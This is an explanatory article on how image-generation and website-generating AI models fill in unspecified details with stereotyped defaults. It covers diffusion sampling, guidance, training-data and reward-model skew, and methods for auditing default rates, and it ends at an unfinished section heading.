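# Implicit preferences and stereotyped defaults in image- and design-generating AI models

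## How a model fills in what the request leaves out

Text-to-image models produce a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can use the same kind of description to write the code for a website or an app screen. The prompt is nearly always much less detailed than the result, so the model has to supply most of the detail. Over many requests, it tends to repeat the same faces, colours and layouts, some of which follow social stereotypes. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) mention image models that show men in professional roles when the prompt leaves gender open.

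An image generated from the prompt "a photo of a doctor" contains many details that the prompt doesn't specify. The person has an apparent gender, age and skin colour, hair of some length, and a face that is smiling or not. They wear something, probably a white coat, over other clothes, and behind them is a ward, a corridor or a grey studio backdrop. The prompt also leaves open the lighting, the camera's height and distance, and how much of the body is in the frame. Even the choice to show a physician is an interpretation, since "doctor" can also mean someone with a doctorate.

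Each of these features is an attribute, meaning a feature of an output that can take different values. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "an image of an apple", where the attribute is the apple's colour. A prompt is underspecified when it does not state which value an attribute should take. It can be underspecified for some attributes and not others, as "a photo of an elderly doctor" specifies age but not gender or lighting. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) sorted questions about such open details into twelve categories, including layout, lighting, viewpoint, clothing and the number of objects. One of their prompts, "capital letter a", did not specify a colour, and the model produced a dark green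 letter.

### Why a picture has to be specific

Words refer to things mostly by convention rather than resemblance, so an English sentence about a doctor can be complete without mentioning gender, light or colour. A photographic picture refers by resemblance, and every pixel needs a colour, so a picture of a doctor has to show skin, clothes and shadows even if the request doesn't mention them.

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, examined what ordinary descriptions omit. An image of "a monkey cutting a cake" needs some cutting instrument. An image of "a man counting money in a car" needs banknotes of a particular currency and a steering wheel on the left or the right, which together more or less determine the country. They expected a model to rely on correlations in its training data when the text leaves out such details,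 so "a boss addressing workers" might well produce a masculine boss.

Pictures can leave some details vague. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest using stick figures, blurred backgrounds and people who face away from the viewer. But each device avoids one choice by making another, such as the drawing style for a stick figure or the pose for a person facing away. Hutchinson and colleagues consider it more practical to return a set of varied pictures that together cover what the text allows. Image services can do this but usually don't. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide for developers, its interface returns a single image unless the developer asks for more.

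### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Many text-to-image models are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise in small steps. To train one, developers collect a very large number of captioned images, often from the web. They add random noise to these images, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing else remains, and train a neural network to predict the added noise from the noisy image, the amount of noise and the caption. The network thereby learns what sort of image tends to lie under the noise when the caption mentions, for example, a doctor.

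To make a new picture, the program then runs through these steps:

1. A text encoder, itself a neural network, turns the prompt into lists of numbers that the image network can use.
2. The program fills a grid with random numbers. On a screen they would look like television static, a comparison that *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses. A whole number called the seed determines the draw, so the same seed, prompt and settings give the same picture again.
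3. The network predicts the noise in the grid and the program removes part of it. The program repeats this on the slightly cleaner result. Yamamoto and colleagues, who worked with the open model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, used 28 such steps.
4. Within each step, guidance pushes the result towards the prompt. The network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference between them.
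5. A decoder expands the finished grid, which holds the picture in compressed form, into pixels.

The guidance rule is short enough to write out:

prediction used = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

With w = 1, the program uses only the prediction that takes the prompt into account. Yamamoto and colleagues set w to 4.5. Higher values make the picture follow the prompt more closely and reduce variety, which can increase a skew the model already has.

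A user who keeps the model and its settings fixed can still vary the prompt and the seed, which *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) treats as the main sources of variation in the output. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) gives the example of making five pictures of tulips by drawing five starting noises and running each with the same prompt. Any differences between the pictures come from the noise.

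The noise has a surprisingly large effect on the picture. According to *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), pictures of a lion and a cat made from the same seed often share a pose, a palette or a composition. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) describes a test in which Stable Diffusion 2.1 was prompted to draw exactly four objects of some kind against various backgrounds. One seed produced 14 correct pictures out of 16, while another produced 3.

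Researchers partly understand how an image model turns random noise into a man or a woman when the prompt doesn't specify gender. Zaleska and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate images from prompts such as "a photo of a person" and trained simple classifiers to predict the apparent gender of the finished picture from the network's internal activity. The classifiers did better on activity just after the self-attention layers, where parts of the picture exchange information, than just after the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters. The researchers argue that the choice has to start in the noise because the prompt doesn't mention gender. On their account, chance hints of a hairstyle in one region and lipstick in another reinforce each other until the whole picture is consistent. An intervention supports this explanation. The researchers pushed the network's activity towards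 one gender or the other at random and measured how far the resulting gender split was from a chosen reference, with 0 as a perfect match. The distance fell from 0.564 to 0.085 when they intervened after self-attention, but only to 0.365 when they intervened after cross-attention.

Attributes also settle at different times. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) changed the prompt partway through generation, for example from "a realistic photo of a person" to "a realistic photo of an old person", and checked whether the change still showed in the result. Across five models, style, weather, time of day and colour could be changed only early on. Age and gender could be changed until about the middle, and accessories such as glasses usually until later. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model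 to answer questions about the finished picture from the image model's internal activity at steps 6, 13 and 21. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were largely readable by step 6, whereas clothing and colour became readable later. The two studies seem to disagree about colour, but they measured different things, and Yamamoto and colleagues caution that a detail may be present before their method can read it. It is safer to conclude that scene-wide features such as lighting settle early.

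None of this explains the proportions of men and women in the pictures. The starting noise comes from the same bell curve whatever the prompt, and it favors neither sex. The share of starting noises that lead to a picture of a man depends on the prompt and on what the network learned in training. Variety in general depends on the same two things. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) reports that short prompts give a wide range of pictures across seeds, and long, detailed prompts a much narrower one. But a short prompt does not guarantee variety. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026) found in *Breaking the Lock-in* that recent models often produce overly similar pictures from one prompt because runs with different seeds converge early.

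### How a language model makes a website

A web page is a text file. HTML lists what is on the page, such as headings, paragraphs, buttons and images, and CSS sets how these look. A language model writes both the way it writes prose, one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the prompt and everything it has written so far. The program running the model then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats.

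Suppose a model is asked for "a landing page for my shop" and has just written "background-color:" in the CSS. It now has to choose a colour, and the prompt gives it little guidance. The colour it picks becomes part of the text that shapes all later choices, so after a near-black background, pale lettering is far more probable than dark. If the model leaves a property out, the browser applies its own default style, typically black serif text on white.

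*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that builds a complete interactive page for any prompt. The request "History of time keeping devices" gave only a subject, and the system produced a dark page titled "Chronos: A History of Timekeeping", with a vertical timeline of six eras, text and pictures on alternating sides, and sections that fade in as the reader scrolls. When the system calls an image model for illustrations, the language model writes the image prompt. The language model's instructions state that the image model receives only that prompt, so it has to fill in any detail the language model omits.

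The two methods overlap in their use for pictures and text. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) discusses diffusion models that write text by refining the whole passage over several rounds, with no fixed left-to-right order. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation that is part of a language model, unlike the company's earlier DALL·E 3 series. OpenAI's developer documentation counts "image tokens" in the output, which suggests that such models build pictures from tokens too.

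### What a product adds around the generator

People rarely use a bare model. They use a product, such as a chatbot that draws or a generative UI tool (a product in which a language model writes a working website or interface from a description). Between the user's words and the result, such a product typically has these stages:

1. The user writes a prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises people to describe subject, composition, style and constraints. Someone who types "a doctor" has supplied the subject.
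2. The product adds system instructions, a standing text by the developer that the user normally does not see. In an early prototype of the Google system these ran to about 3,000 words and required Tailwind CSS, a popular library of ready-made styles.
3. A language model may expand or change the prompt, a step known as prompt rewriting. OpenAI's *Images* reference page for developers lists a field that holds the revised prompt.
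4. The generator makes the picture or the page.
5. A filter checks the result. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI describes a monitoring model that inspects each finished image and blocks those that violate its policies before the user sees them. Other checks run earlier and can refuse a request before any image exists.

Any of these stages can decide an attribute. Leviathan and colleagues replaced the short passage on style in their system instructions with more detailed versions, called "Classic" and "Wizard Green". The pages and the generated images and icons took on the new colours and fonts. A user could not tell from the page alone whether its look came from the instructions or from the model's training. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that searches the web and reasons about a basic prompt on the way to the final image, which gives the system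 more opportunities to fill in detail.

### Defaults and default rates

A default is the value, or spread of values, that a model produces for an attribute when the prompt leaves it open. In the notation of probability it is the conditional distribution

p(attribute | prompt),

the probability of each value of the attribute given the prompt. The default rate is the share of outputs from an underspecified prompt that show one given value.

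If someone runs the prompt "a photo of a doctor" with ten different seeds, nine pictures might appear to show a man and one a woman. The estimated default for apparent gender is then 0.9 for "man" and 0.1 for "woman", and the default rate of "man" is 90%. The same ten pictures also give a default for every other attribute. For example, all ten doctors might wear white coats, and six might stand in a corridor.

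The seed that produced the woman will produce the same picture every time, so a single picture is poor evidence of a default in either direction. Ten pictures are better evidence. If the model produced men and women equally often, a split of nine to one or more extreme would occur in about 2% of sets of ten, so some skew is likely. The size of the skew is much less certain, because nine men out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Zaleska and colleagues generated 500 images per prompt. If 450 of those showed men, the range would shrink to between 87% and 92%.

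When the formula is applied to a product, the prompt is what the user typed, and the distribution reflects every stage of the product. Suppose the rewriting step adds the word "female" to half of all requests for a doctor, and the generator always complies. If the other half still come out 90% male, the product's default rate for "man" is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, although the generator's own rate is still 90%.

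A stereotype is a widely recognised association between a social group and a trait, role or setting, such as "doctors are men". Some defaults, such as a dark green letter A, don't involve a stereotype. A default is an implicit preference only if it still influences the output when the prompt asks for something else. Using the term doesn't imply that the model has wishes or experience. The ten pictures don't show whether the model has an implicit preference, because nobody asked it for a woman.

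## From skewed training data to skewed defaults

People often conflate three distributions when they explain a lopsided default by saying that the data are biased. For engineers, the first is the share of women among people who work as engineers in a given country, the second is the share of women in the training pictures whose captions mention an engineer, and the third is the share of women in the pictures that a model makes from the prompt "a photo of an engineer".

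These shares can differ in either direction. Suppose 15% of a country's engineers are women, but photographers like to show women in hard hats, so women make up 25% of the engineers in the training set. If a model then draws women as 15% of engineers, its outputs match the labour statistics but exaggerate the male majority in its training data.

Amplification is the amount by which a skew in a model's outputs exceeds the same skew in its training data. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, point out that some reports of amplification compare outputs with real-world statistics instead. Such a comparison can't show whether a model intensified the skew in its data or copied it, so it gives a developer little help in deciding whether to work on the data or the model.

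Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured amplification for apparent gender with the formula

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. If T is 25 and G is 10, the result is 40 − 25, or 15 percentage points. A negative result means that the outputs are more balanced than the data. The formula breaks down when the majority switches: 30% women in training and 70% in the outputs gives zero. Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations where that happened.

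Steps such as captioning, filtering, tuning on human ratings, choosing sampling settings and, in many products, rewriting prompts can change a skew in the training images before it reaches the output. An audit can find similar skews at two of these steps without showing that one caused the other. To show causation, researchers have to change one step, keep the rest fixed and compare the outputs.

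### What captions leave unsaid

A training set starts with what people photograph and put online. The captions determine which words the model connects with which pictures, and caption writers tend to mention what is unusual. This habit explains much of what Seshadri and colleagues found in 2023.

Researchers studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which were trained on pictures from LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]", and compared them with 500 training pictures drawn at random from those whose captions named the occupation. They used an image classifier to estimate apparent gender in both sets. For version 1.4, the gender skew was on average 12.57 percentage points greater in the generated pictures than in the training pictures.

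The prompts never stated the person's gender, but on average 59.5% of the captions did. The captions did so unevenly, stating the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones.

For example, suppose a training set has 100 pictures of mechanics, 20 of which show women. At those rates, about 6 of the pictures of women and 56 of the pictures of men have captions that don't mention gender, so women make up only about 10% of the pictures with such captions. A model that had learned that proportion perfectly would draw about 10% women for "a photo of a mechanic". Compared with the whole training set, it would seem to have amplified the skew by 10 points.

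Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with training pictures whose captions were more like the prompts:

| Training pictures used for comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |

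The two restrictions together removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. When the researchers instead used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points, or 2.05 for captions that didn't state gender. In the main comparison, the remaining amplification varied with the prompt's wording, from 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of".

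A prompt like "a mechanic", which doesn't specify gender, still produces images with roughly the same gender skew as the training images whose captions don't specify it. The study changes the explanation for that skew by showing that a model can produce it while copying its data fairly faithfully.

Later researchers agree that some amplification remains. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, cite studies in which recent models exaggerate the imbalances in their training data, more strongly for occupations associated with men than for those associated with women. They describe the mechanisms as poorly understood.

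Captions may plausibly play a causal role, but this has been only partly tested. Using captions as prompts showed that changing the prompt's wording matters. Seshadri and colleagues also suggested rewriting training captions to resemble real prompts, but they didn't train a model that way.

Captions also influence what a model depicts for a given word. Training captions used "president" for the heads of business associations, a cricket board and a basketball team's operations, but the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" produced images of national leaders. The usual explanation for the indigo buttons on generated websites is also that such buttons were common in the training data.

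### Filtering by a learned aesthetic score

Developers usually filter the data they collect before training on it. One influential filter is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small neural network that estimates how much people would like a picture on a scale from 1 to 10. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on a dataset selected with it. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examines which images the predictor selects and how LAION, a non-profit, made it.

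The predictor was trained on three sets of rated pictures. About 60% came from an English-language photography contest site, 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by AI enthusiasts, and 6% were pictures with logos rated by 18 volunteers. The contest pictures had about 200 ratings each, but the typical picture in the other two sets had only one. LAION's founder chose the network's design and the data mix largely by looking at the results.

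About 1.2 billion pictures in LAION-5B score at least 4.5, but only about 625,000 score at least 6.5. Taylor and colleagues checked which words appeared in the smaller set's captions more often than chance would predict. Captions mentioning women were overrepresented, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were underrepresented. In the smaller set, 15,706 captions contained "woman" or "women", and 20 contained "lesbian" or "lesbians".

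The scores also depend on style. Of 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, 177 reached 6.5. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but none from the departments of Islamic art or of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. This may partly reflect a preference for flat pictures over photographs of objects, but scores also varied by style among paintings. In a collection from the art encyclopedia WikiArt, 208 of 214 works by the Paris cityscape painter Edouard Cortès reached the threshold, compared with 1 of 762 by Picasso.

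A filter like this changes the training set, but Taylor and colleagues did not test whether it also changes a model's defaults. Testing this directly would mean training one model on filtered pictures and another on unfiltered ones, then comparing what they draw. The earlier gender study contains a weak hint. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had more training on aesthetically filtered pictures than version 1.4, showed slightly less amplification (12.07 points against 12.57). A general surplus of women in the filtered set therefore need not change how often a model draws engineers as women. For newer models, outsiders often can't tell which filter the developer used. The description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, for example, mentions only "filtered publicly available data".

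### Sharpening by guidance and temperature

A program can also increase a skew after training, simply by the way it draws outputs from the model. Some common settings make likely outputs even likelier and unlikely ones rarer. In the idealised case of this sharpening, the program raises each probability to a power k and rescales the results to add up to one:

sharpened share of a value = (its share)^k ÷ (sum of all the shares, each raised to the power k)

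Suppose a model has learned to draw men 70% of the time and women 30%. Squaring these shares (k = 2) gives 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 84% and 16%. The share of men has grown by 14 points with no change to the data or the network. With k = 3, the split is about 93% to 7%, while an even split stays even for any k.

In a language model, temperature has this effect on the choice of each token. A temperature of T raises the probabilities to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 0.5 squares them.

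Guidance in an image model is a little more complicated, because it uses predictions with and without the prompt. In the idealised form that Kim and colleagues give, the probability of a picture is proportional to

p(picture) × p(prompt | picture)^w

where w is the guidance scale. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to

p(picture | prompt)^w ÷ p(picture)^(w − 1)

The effect therefore depends on what the model draws without a prompt. Suppose all pictures of men count as one outcome, all pictures of women count as another, and w is 2. If the model draws men and women equally often without a prompt, the 70:30 split becomes 84:16, as before. If it already draws 70% men, the split stays at 70:30, and if it draws 70% women, the split becomes 93:7. In this idealised form, guidance exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes. Kim and colleagues likewise observed less amplification when the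 skews with and without the prompt were similar.

Real guidance only approximates this calculation. Pictures of men vary in how well they fit the prompt, and so do pictures of women. The program also applies guidance separately at each denoising step, using imperfect predictions, so the finished pictures don't exactly follow the idealised distribution. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore treats the formula as a local description of a step.

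Experiments support the link between sampling and skew. Kim and colleagues found that the skew of the image model FLUX.2 grew as they raised the guidance scale. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had been balanced at one scale lost its balance at others. The researchers then changed only the guidance calculation, replacing its empty prompt with one shifted along a direction such as male to female. This kept the group shares much steadier across scales without retraining the image network.

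Sampling settings other than guidance also affect skew. Roos and colleagues kept trained models fixed and varied settings such as the number of steps and the amount of fresh noise added along the way. Some settings amplified a skew and others reduced it, both in models trained on deliberately skewed pictures and in Stable Diffusion. An amplification figure therefore applies to a model only at the settings used to measure it.

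Evidence from language models shows that sharpening at this stage can't be the whole explanation. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, in tests where models had to choose evenly among options, they gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases, the odds favoring one option over another were more than a million to one. Even a temperature of 2 would only reduce such odds to about a thousand to one. The paper links the problem to the training that teaches models to follow instructions, which happens before anyone sets a temperature.

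### Tuning on human ratings

Developers often tune a trained model on human preferences. In a common version, raters rank several outputs for the same prompt, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Developers then adjust the generator to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher.

Raters may favour typical outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a 2025 study of text by Zhang and others, in which raters tended to prefer answers that the untuned model assigned a higher probability, even among equally correct answers. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this tendency, because a model that predicted the raters' choices perfectly would reproduce it.

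The mathematics connects this tendency to sharpening. In the standard formulation, the best tuned model gives each output a probability proportional to

p × exp(r ÷ β)

where p is its probability before tuning, r is its reward, and β sets how strongly the tuning holds the model to its starting point. Suppose typicality adds a × log p to the reward, for some positive number a. The probability is then proportional to p^(1 + a/β), multiplied by whatever the rest of the reward contributes. If a equals β, the power is 2. In the simplified case of two outcomes, a 70:30 split becomes 84:16 even if the raters think that both are equally good.

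Actual language models don't all follow this pattern. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which variety survived training on example answers but fell during preference tuning. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that the largest loss comes at different stages in different model families, and that some models end up more varied than the data they should match. Relatively few examples in later training can also create a default. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced the recurring combination of the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in an open model's later training data.

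For images, the best evidence concerns attractive faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. Participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. They tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other real photograph, even when asked about image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

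Mannering and colleagues then checked whether reward models had the same bias. They edited 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in photographs of 100 faces. For four of the five models trained on human preferences, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score, at 0.49 to 0.68. The exception was ImageReward, at 0.30. Its raters' instructions had put less weight on personal taste. Two comparison models without preference training did not show the pattern. These results are consistent with reward models picking up the bias from raters, but the researchers did not retrain a reward model on different ratings to confirm it.

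Mannering and colleagues did directly test the next link, from reward model to generator. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a smaller face generator to score higher with two of the biased reward models. Over three rounds of training, the faces became more attractive according to an automatic classifier, and noticeably younger and more female. The classifier was trained on labeled celebrity photographs, so it measures attractiveness narrowly, but the changes in apparent age and gender don't depend on that measure.

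Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, also found shifts in apparent race when they adjusted the starting noise, rather than the generators' weights, to raise a reward model's score. The prompts, such as "A photo of a doctor", did not state race or gender, but the researchers chose starting noise that initially produced a person of a particular group. Among people a classifier initially labelled as non-White, 89.2% were labelled as White after the adjustment when the reward model was HPS, and 76.1% when it was ImageReward. People initially labelled as White nearly always kept that label.

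The direction of the reward evidently mattered, because when Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered the score instead of raising it, the pictures mostly kept people non-White. That result makes it less likely that this starting noise was so unusual that any disturbance would have returned the picture to the generator's default.

They also scored sets of similar pictures that differed mainly in the person's apparent race or gender. Scores tended to be higher for men in occupations that are mostly male according to US labour statistics, and higher for women in mostly female ones. However, men scored higher in a substantial number of majority-female occupations, while women did not score higher in any majority-male occupation.

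The direction of the gender shift depends on the reward model and the prompt. With ImageReward, adjusting the noise turned more than 39% of the women in Abdel Magid and colleagues' pictures into men, whereas the fine-tuned face generators produced more women. Because Abdel Magid and colleagues changed only the noise, their results don't show how preference tuning has affected any commercial model.

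Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, gives reason to be less convinced by results from generated faces alone. Xu lightened and darkened the skin in otherwise unchanged pictures and scored them with four models. On generated faces, the LAION predictor appeared to favour darker skin strongly. On photographs of 210 real people, that effect changed direction and shrank to less than a sixth of its size. The LAION predictor and PickScore mostly gave lower scores to altered photographs, whether the skin was lightened or darkened. Xu notes that this neither confirms nor refutes the findings on race, because apparent race involves much more than skin tone.

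Human ratings can shape defaults even without tuning, because developers compare models on public leaderboards where visitors vote for the better of two pictures. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate such a vote. A set of attractive generated faces scored about 124 Elo points higher than a set of less attractive real ones. A developer could raise a model's rank by making its faces prettier, though the simulation doesn't show that any developer has.

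### How the network carries an unspecified detail

A model with a default still has to settle the details of each picture. Yamamoto and colleagues built a system that answers questions about a picture by reading the image model's internal activity, and their results give some idea of how this happens. At step 6 of 28, the system answered questions about details absent from the prompt better than a vision model that looked at the unfinished picture. It did poorly when the researchers withheld the activity or mixed it up between pictures, so it wasn't merely guessing from the question. This suggests that information about an unspecified detail can be present in the network before a viewer could see it.

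Yamamoto and colleagues also tested whether this information affects the result. They used their system to train small add-ons that pushed pictures towards eight attributes, including watercolour style, golden-hour lighting and rain. When they allowed only small changes to the rest of the picture, the attribute appeared 41% of the time, compared with 17% for an existing method.

In another experiment, they made pairs of pictures from prompts that differed in one attribute, such as "red door" and "blue door", and swapped the activity of selected parts of the network between them. Swapping the 32 most important of 1,375 parts changed the attribute 86% of the time, compared with about 13% for 32 random parts. The prompt's words had less influence at later steps. This may mean that the network increasingly builds on what it has already drawn, which would help an early chance detail persist.

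These interventions show that the parts in question affect the picture. They are weaker evidence about defaults, because the prompts in the exchange experiment named both colours. The experiment located parts that carry a requested colour, but different parts may select the colour when the prompt doesn't name one. Neither experiment covered gender or race. The self-attention experiment by Zaleska and colleagues is closer evidence for those. Yamamoto and colleagues studied a single image model and relied on AI judges to assess the results. Neither study traces a default back to particular training pictures.

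### Loops between pictures and captions

Small biases towards typical content can add up when models use each other's outputs as inputs. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had the image model Stable Diffusion XL draw a picture from a prompt and a second model, LLaVA, describe it. The description became the next prompt, and the loop continued for 100 rounds. They ran 700 loops, using 100 varied prompts at seven temperature settings for LLaVA. One loop began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents, moved to people reading in a library and ended with a luxurious red room.

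The final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. Higher temperatures made successive descriptions differ more but led to largely the same motifs. The number 12 is somewhat uncertain because the researchers used a rule of thumb to choose the number of groups, and the same rule gave between 14 and 20 when they analysed each temperature separately.

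Other models converged too. Hintze and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of four image models and four describing models, and every combination ended in clusters of similar pictures. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed per round, and the choice of image model for only 0.2%. Much of a loop's drift may therefore come from what the describing model mentions and omits, although the measure may be biased towards that conclusion if it compares the descriptions themselves. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) also found that a loop settles quickly, with successive pictures generally quite similar from the second round on.

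The same sort of repetition can appear in pictures made for a single request. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) contains three pictures each for "marriage" and "freedom" from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Wedding rings and hearts recur for marriage, and open arms or released birds for freedom. Three pictures per concept is a very small sample, but other models drew the same concepts differently, so these motifs aren't the only way to depict them.

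According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, Hintze attributes the loop motifs largely to the training data, whose common denominator is "what we take pictures of". That is plausible, but the experiments varied the models, prompts and temperatures, not the training pictures. Some longer loops suddenly switched from one generic motif to another after several hundred rounds, so a motif that looks stable at round 100 may not be the final one.

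## Measuring defaults in depicted people, places and objects

To estimate a model's default, an auditor chooses prompts, generates enough pictures, labels the attribute in each one, picks a reference distribution (the spread of values to compare the default with) and computes a statistic. The auditor then works out how much chance and labelling mistakes could have changed the result. Each of these choices can affect the result as much as the choice of model.

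### One audit from start to finish

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model shows men when asked for a CEO. The auditor uses the prompt "a photo of a CEO", which leaves gender open. This example uses one prompt for simplicity, but a careful auditor would try several wordings, since wording affected the measured skew in the study by Seshadri and colleagues.

An auditor should choose the prompts before seeing any pictures, because default rates from prompts selected for their pictures don't describe prompts in general. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately selected scenes by their pictures because they wanted to study strong defaults. From 4,705 candidate scenes, they kept the 1,831 in which the image model Qwen-Image leaned towards a known stereotype. When they generated new pictures for 300 of the kept scenes, only 61.2% still leaned that way, compared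 with 8.7% of 300 rejected scenes. Some of the drop from 100% probably reflects chance, since selecting scenes this way also keeps some that leaned towards the stereotype only by luck.

The auditor generates 100 pictures, each with a different seed, and 92 appear to show men. The estimated default rate is 92%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 96%, which is roughly the range of true rates that fit the result.

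Some products don't return a picture for every request. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned none for 21.2% of Dai and colleagues' neutral prompts, and most of those prompts concerned race, religion or professions. The default rate then covers only the requests that the product fulfilled.

The auditor must then choose a reference distribution, and statistics can't determine which one is right. Compared with equal shares of men and women, 92% is 42 percentage points too high. If the auditor instead uses labour statistics that put men at 70% of CEOs, the gap is 22 points. The interval excludes both 50% and 70%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either gap.

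Entropy measures variety without a reference:

entropy = −(sum of each share × log₂ of that share)

For shares of 0.92 and 0.08, the entropy is 0.40 bits. With two possible values, entropy ranges from 0 when all pictures show the same value to 1 when the split is even. It doesn't show which value is more common, so 92 women and 8 men would give the same result as 92 men and 8 women.

For attributes with more than two values, researchers often divide the entropy by its maximum, the log₂ of the number of values. The result then depends on how many values the auditor lists. If the auditor adds a third gender category and the labeller never uses it, the normalised entropy of the same 100 pictures falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

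Finally, the auditor has to allow for labelling mistakes. Suppose the labeller mistakes 5% of men for women and 5% of women for men. If t is the true share of men, then

observed share = 0.95 × t + 0.05 × (1 − t)

An observed share of 0.92 gives a true share, t, of about 0.97. Symmetric mistakes pull results towards an even split, so the true skew is larger than the observed one. Correcting the ends of the interval in the same way gives about 89% to 100%.

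A labeller may make more mistakes in one direction than the other. If the labeller takes 20% of women for men, perhaps because they have short hair, but only 1% of men for women, the corrected share is about 91%. The auditor therefore needs the error rate in each direction, preferably for pictures from the same model, because an overall accuracy figure isn't enough to correct a default rate.

### Choosing a labeller

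Human labelling is slow, so most large audits now use vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, compared six candidates on 1,000 generated pictures that ten trained annotators had labelled. Three of the six show the range:

| Labeller | Sex | Race | Age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| InternVL | 100.0% | 74.3% | 82.1% |
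| InternVL, further trained on labelled faces | 100.0% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

CLIP, an older model that scores how well a picture fits a text, did little better on age than guessing among the three age groups. If it mislabelled men and women equally often, it would label only about 87% of an all-male set as men. The further training used 195,028 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by race, gender and age.

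A labeller's accuracy can also depend on which model made the pictures. In *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o and human workers to identify the shape of the cakes in 1,800 pictures. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of workers on 99.5% of pictures from SDXL-Turbo, but only 88% of those from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A small difference between two models' measured defaults may therefore come from the labeller.

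Labellers also differ in how often they label a picture as not showing the attribute. Dai and colleagues used two vision-language models to label the same Qwen-Image pictures as showing the stereotypical value, the opposite value or neither. The default rate of the stereotype was 52.5% with Qwen3-VL as labeller and 37.0% with GPT-5.4.

The two labellers chose opposite values for only 0.8% of pictures. They disagreed mostly because GPT-5.4 answered "neither" more often. Without the "neither" answers, the stereotype's share is about 91% for both labellers. An audit should therefore report how many pictures the labeller couldn't classify. Luo and colleagues retry such pictures and discard those that still fail, which is reasonable if there are few. Some attributes, such as sexual orientation, can rarely be read from a picture.

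### Auditing pictures of people

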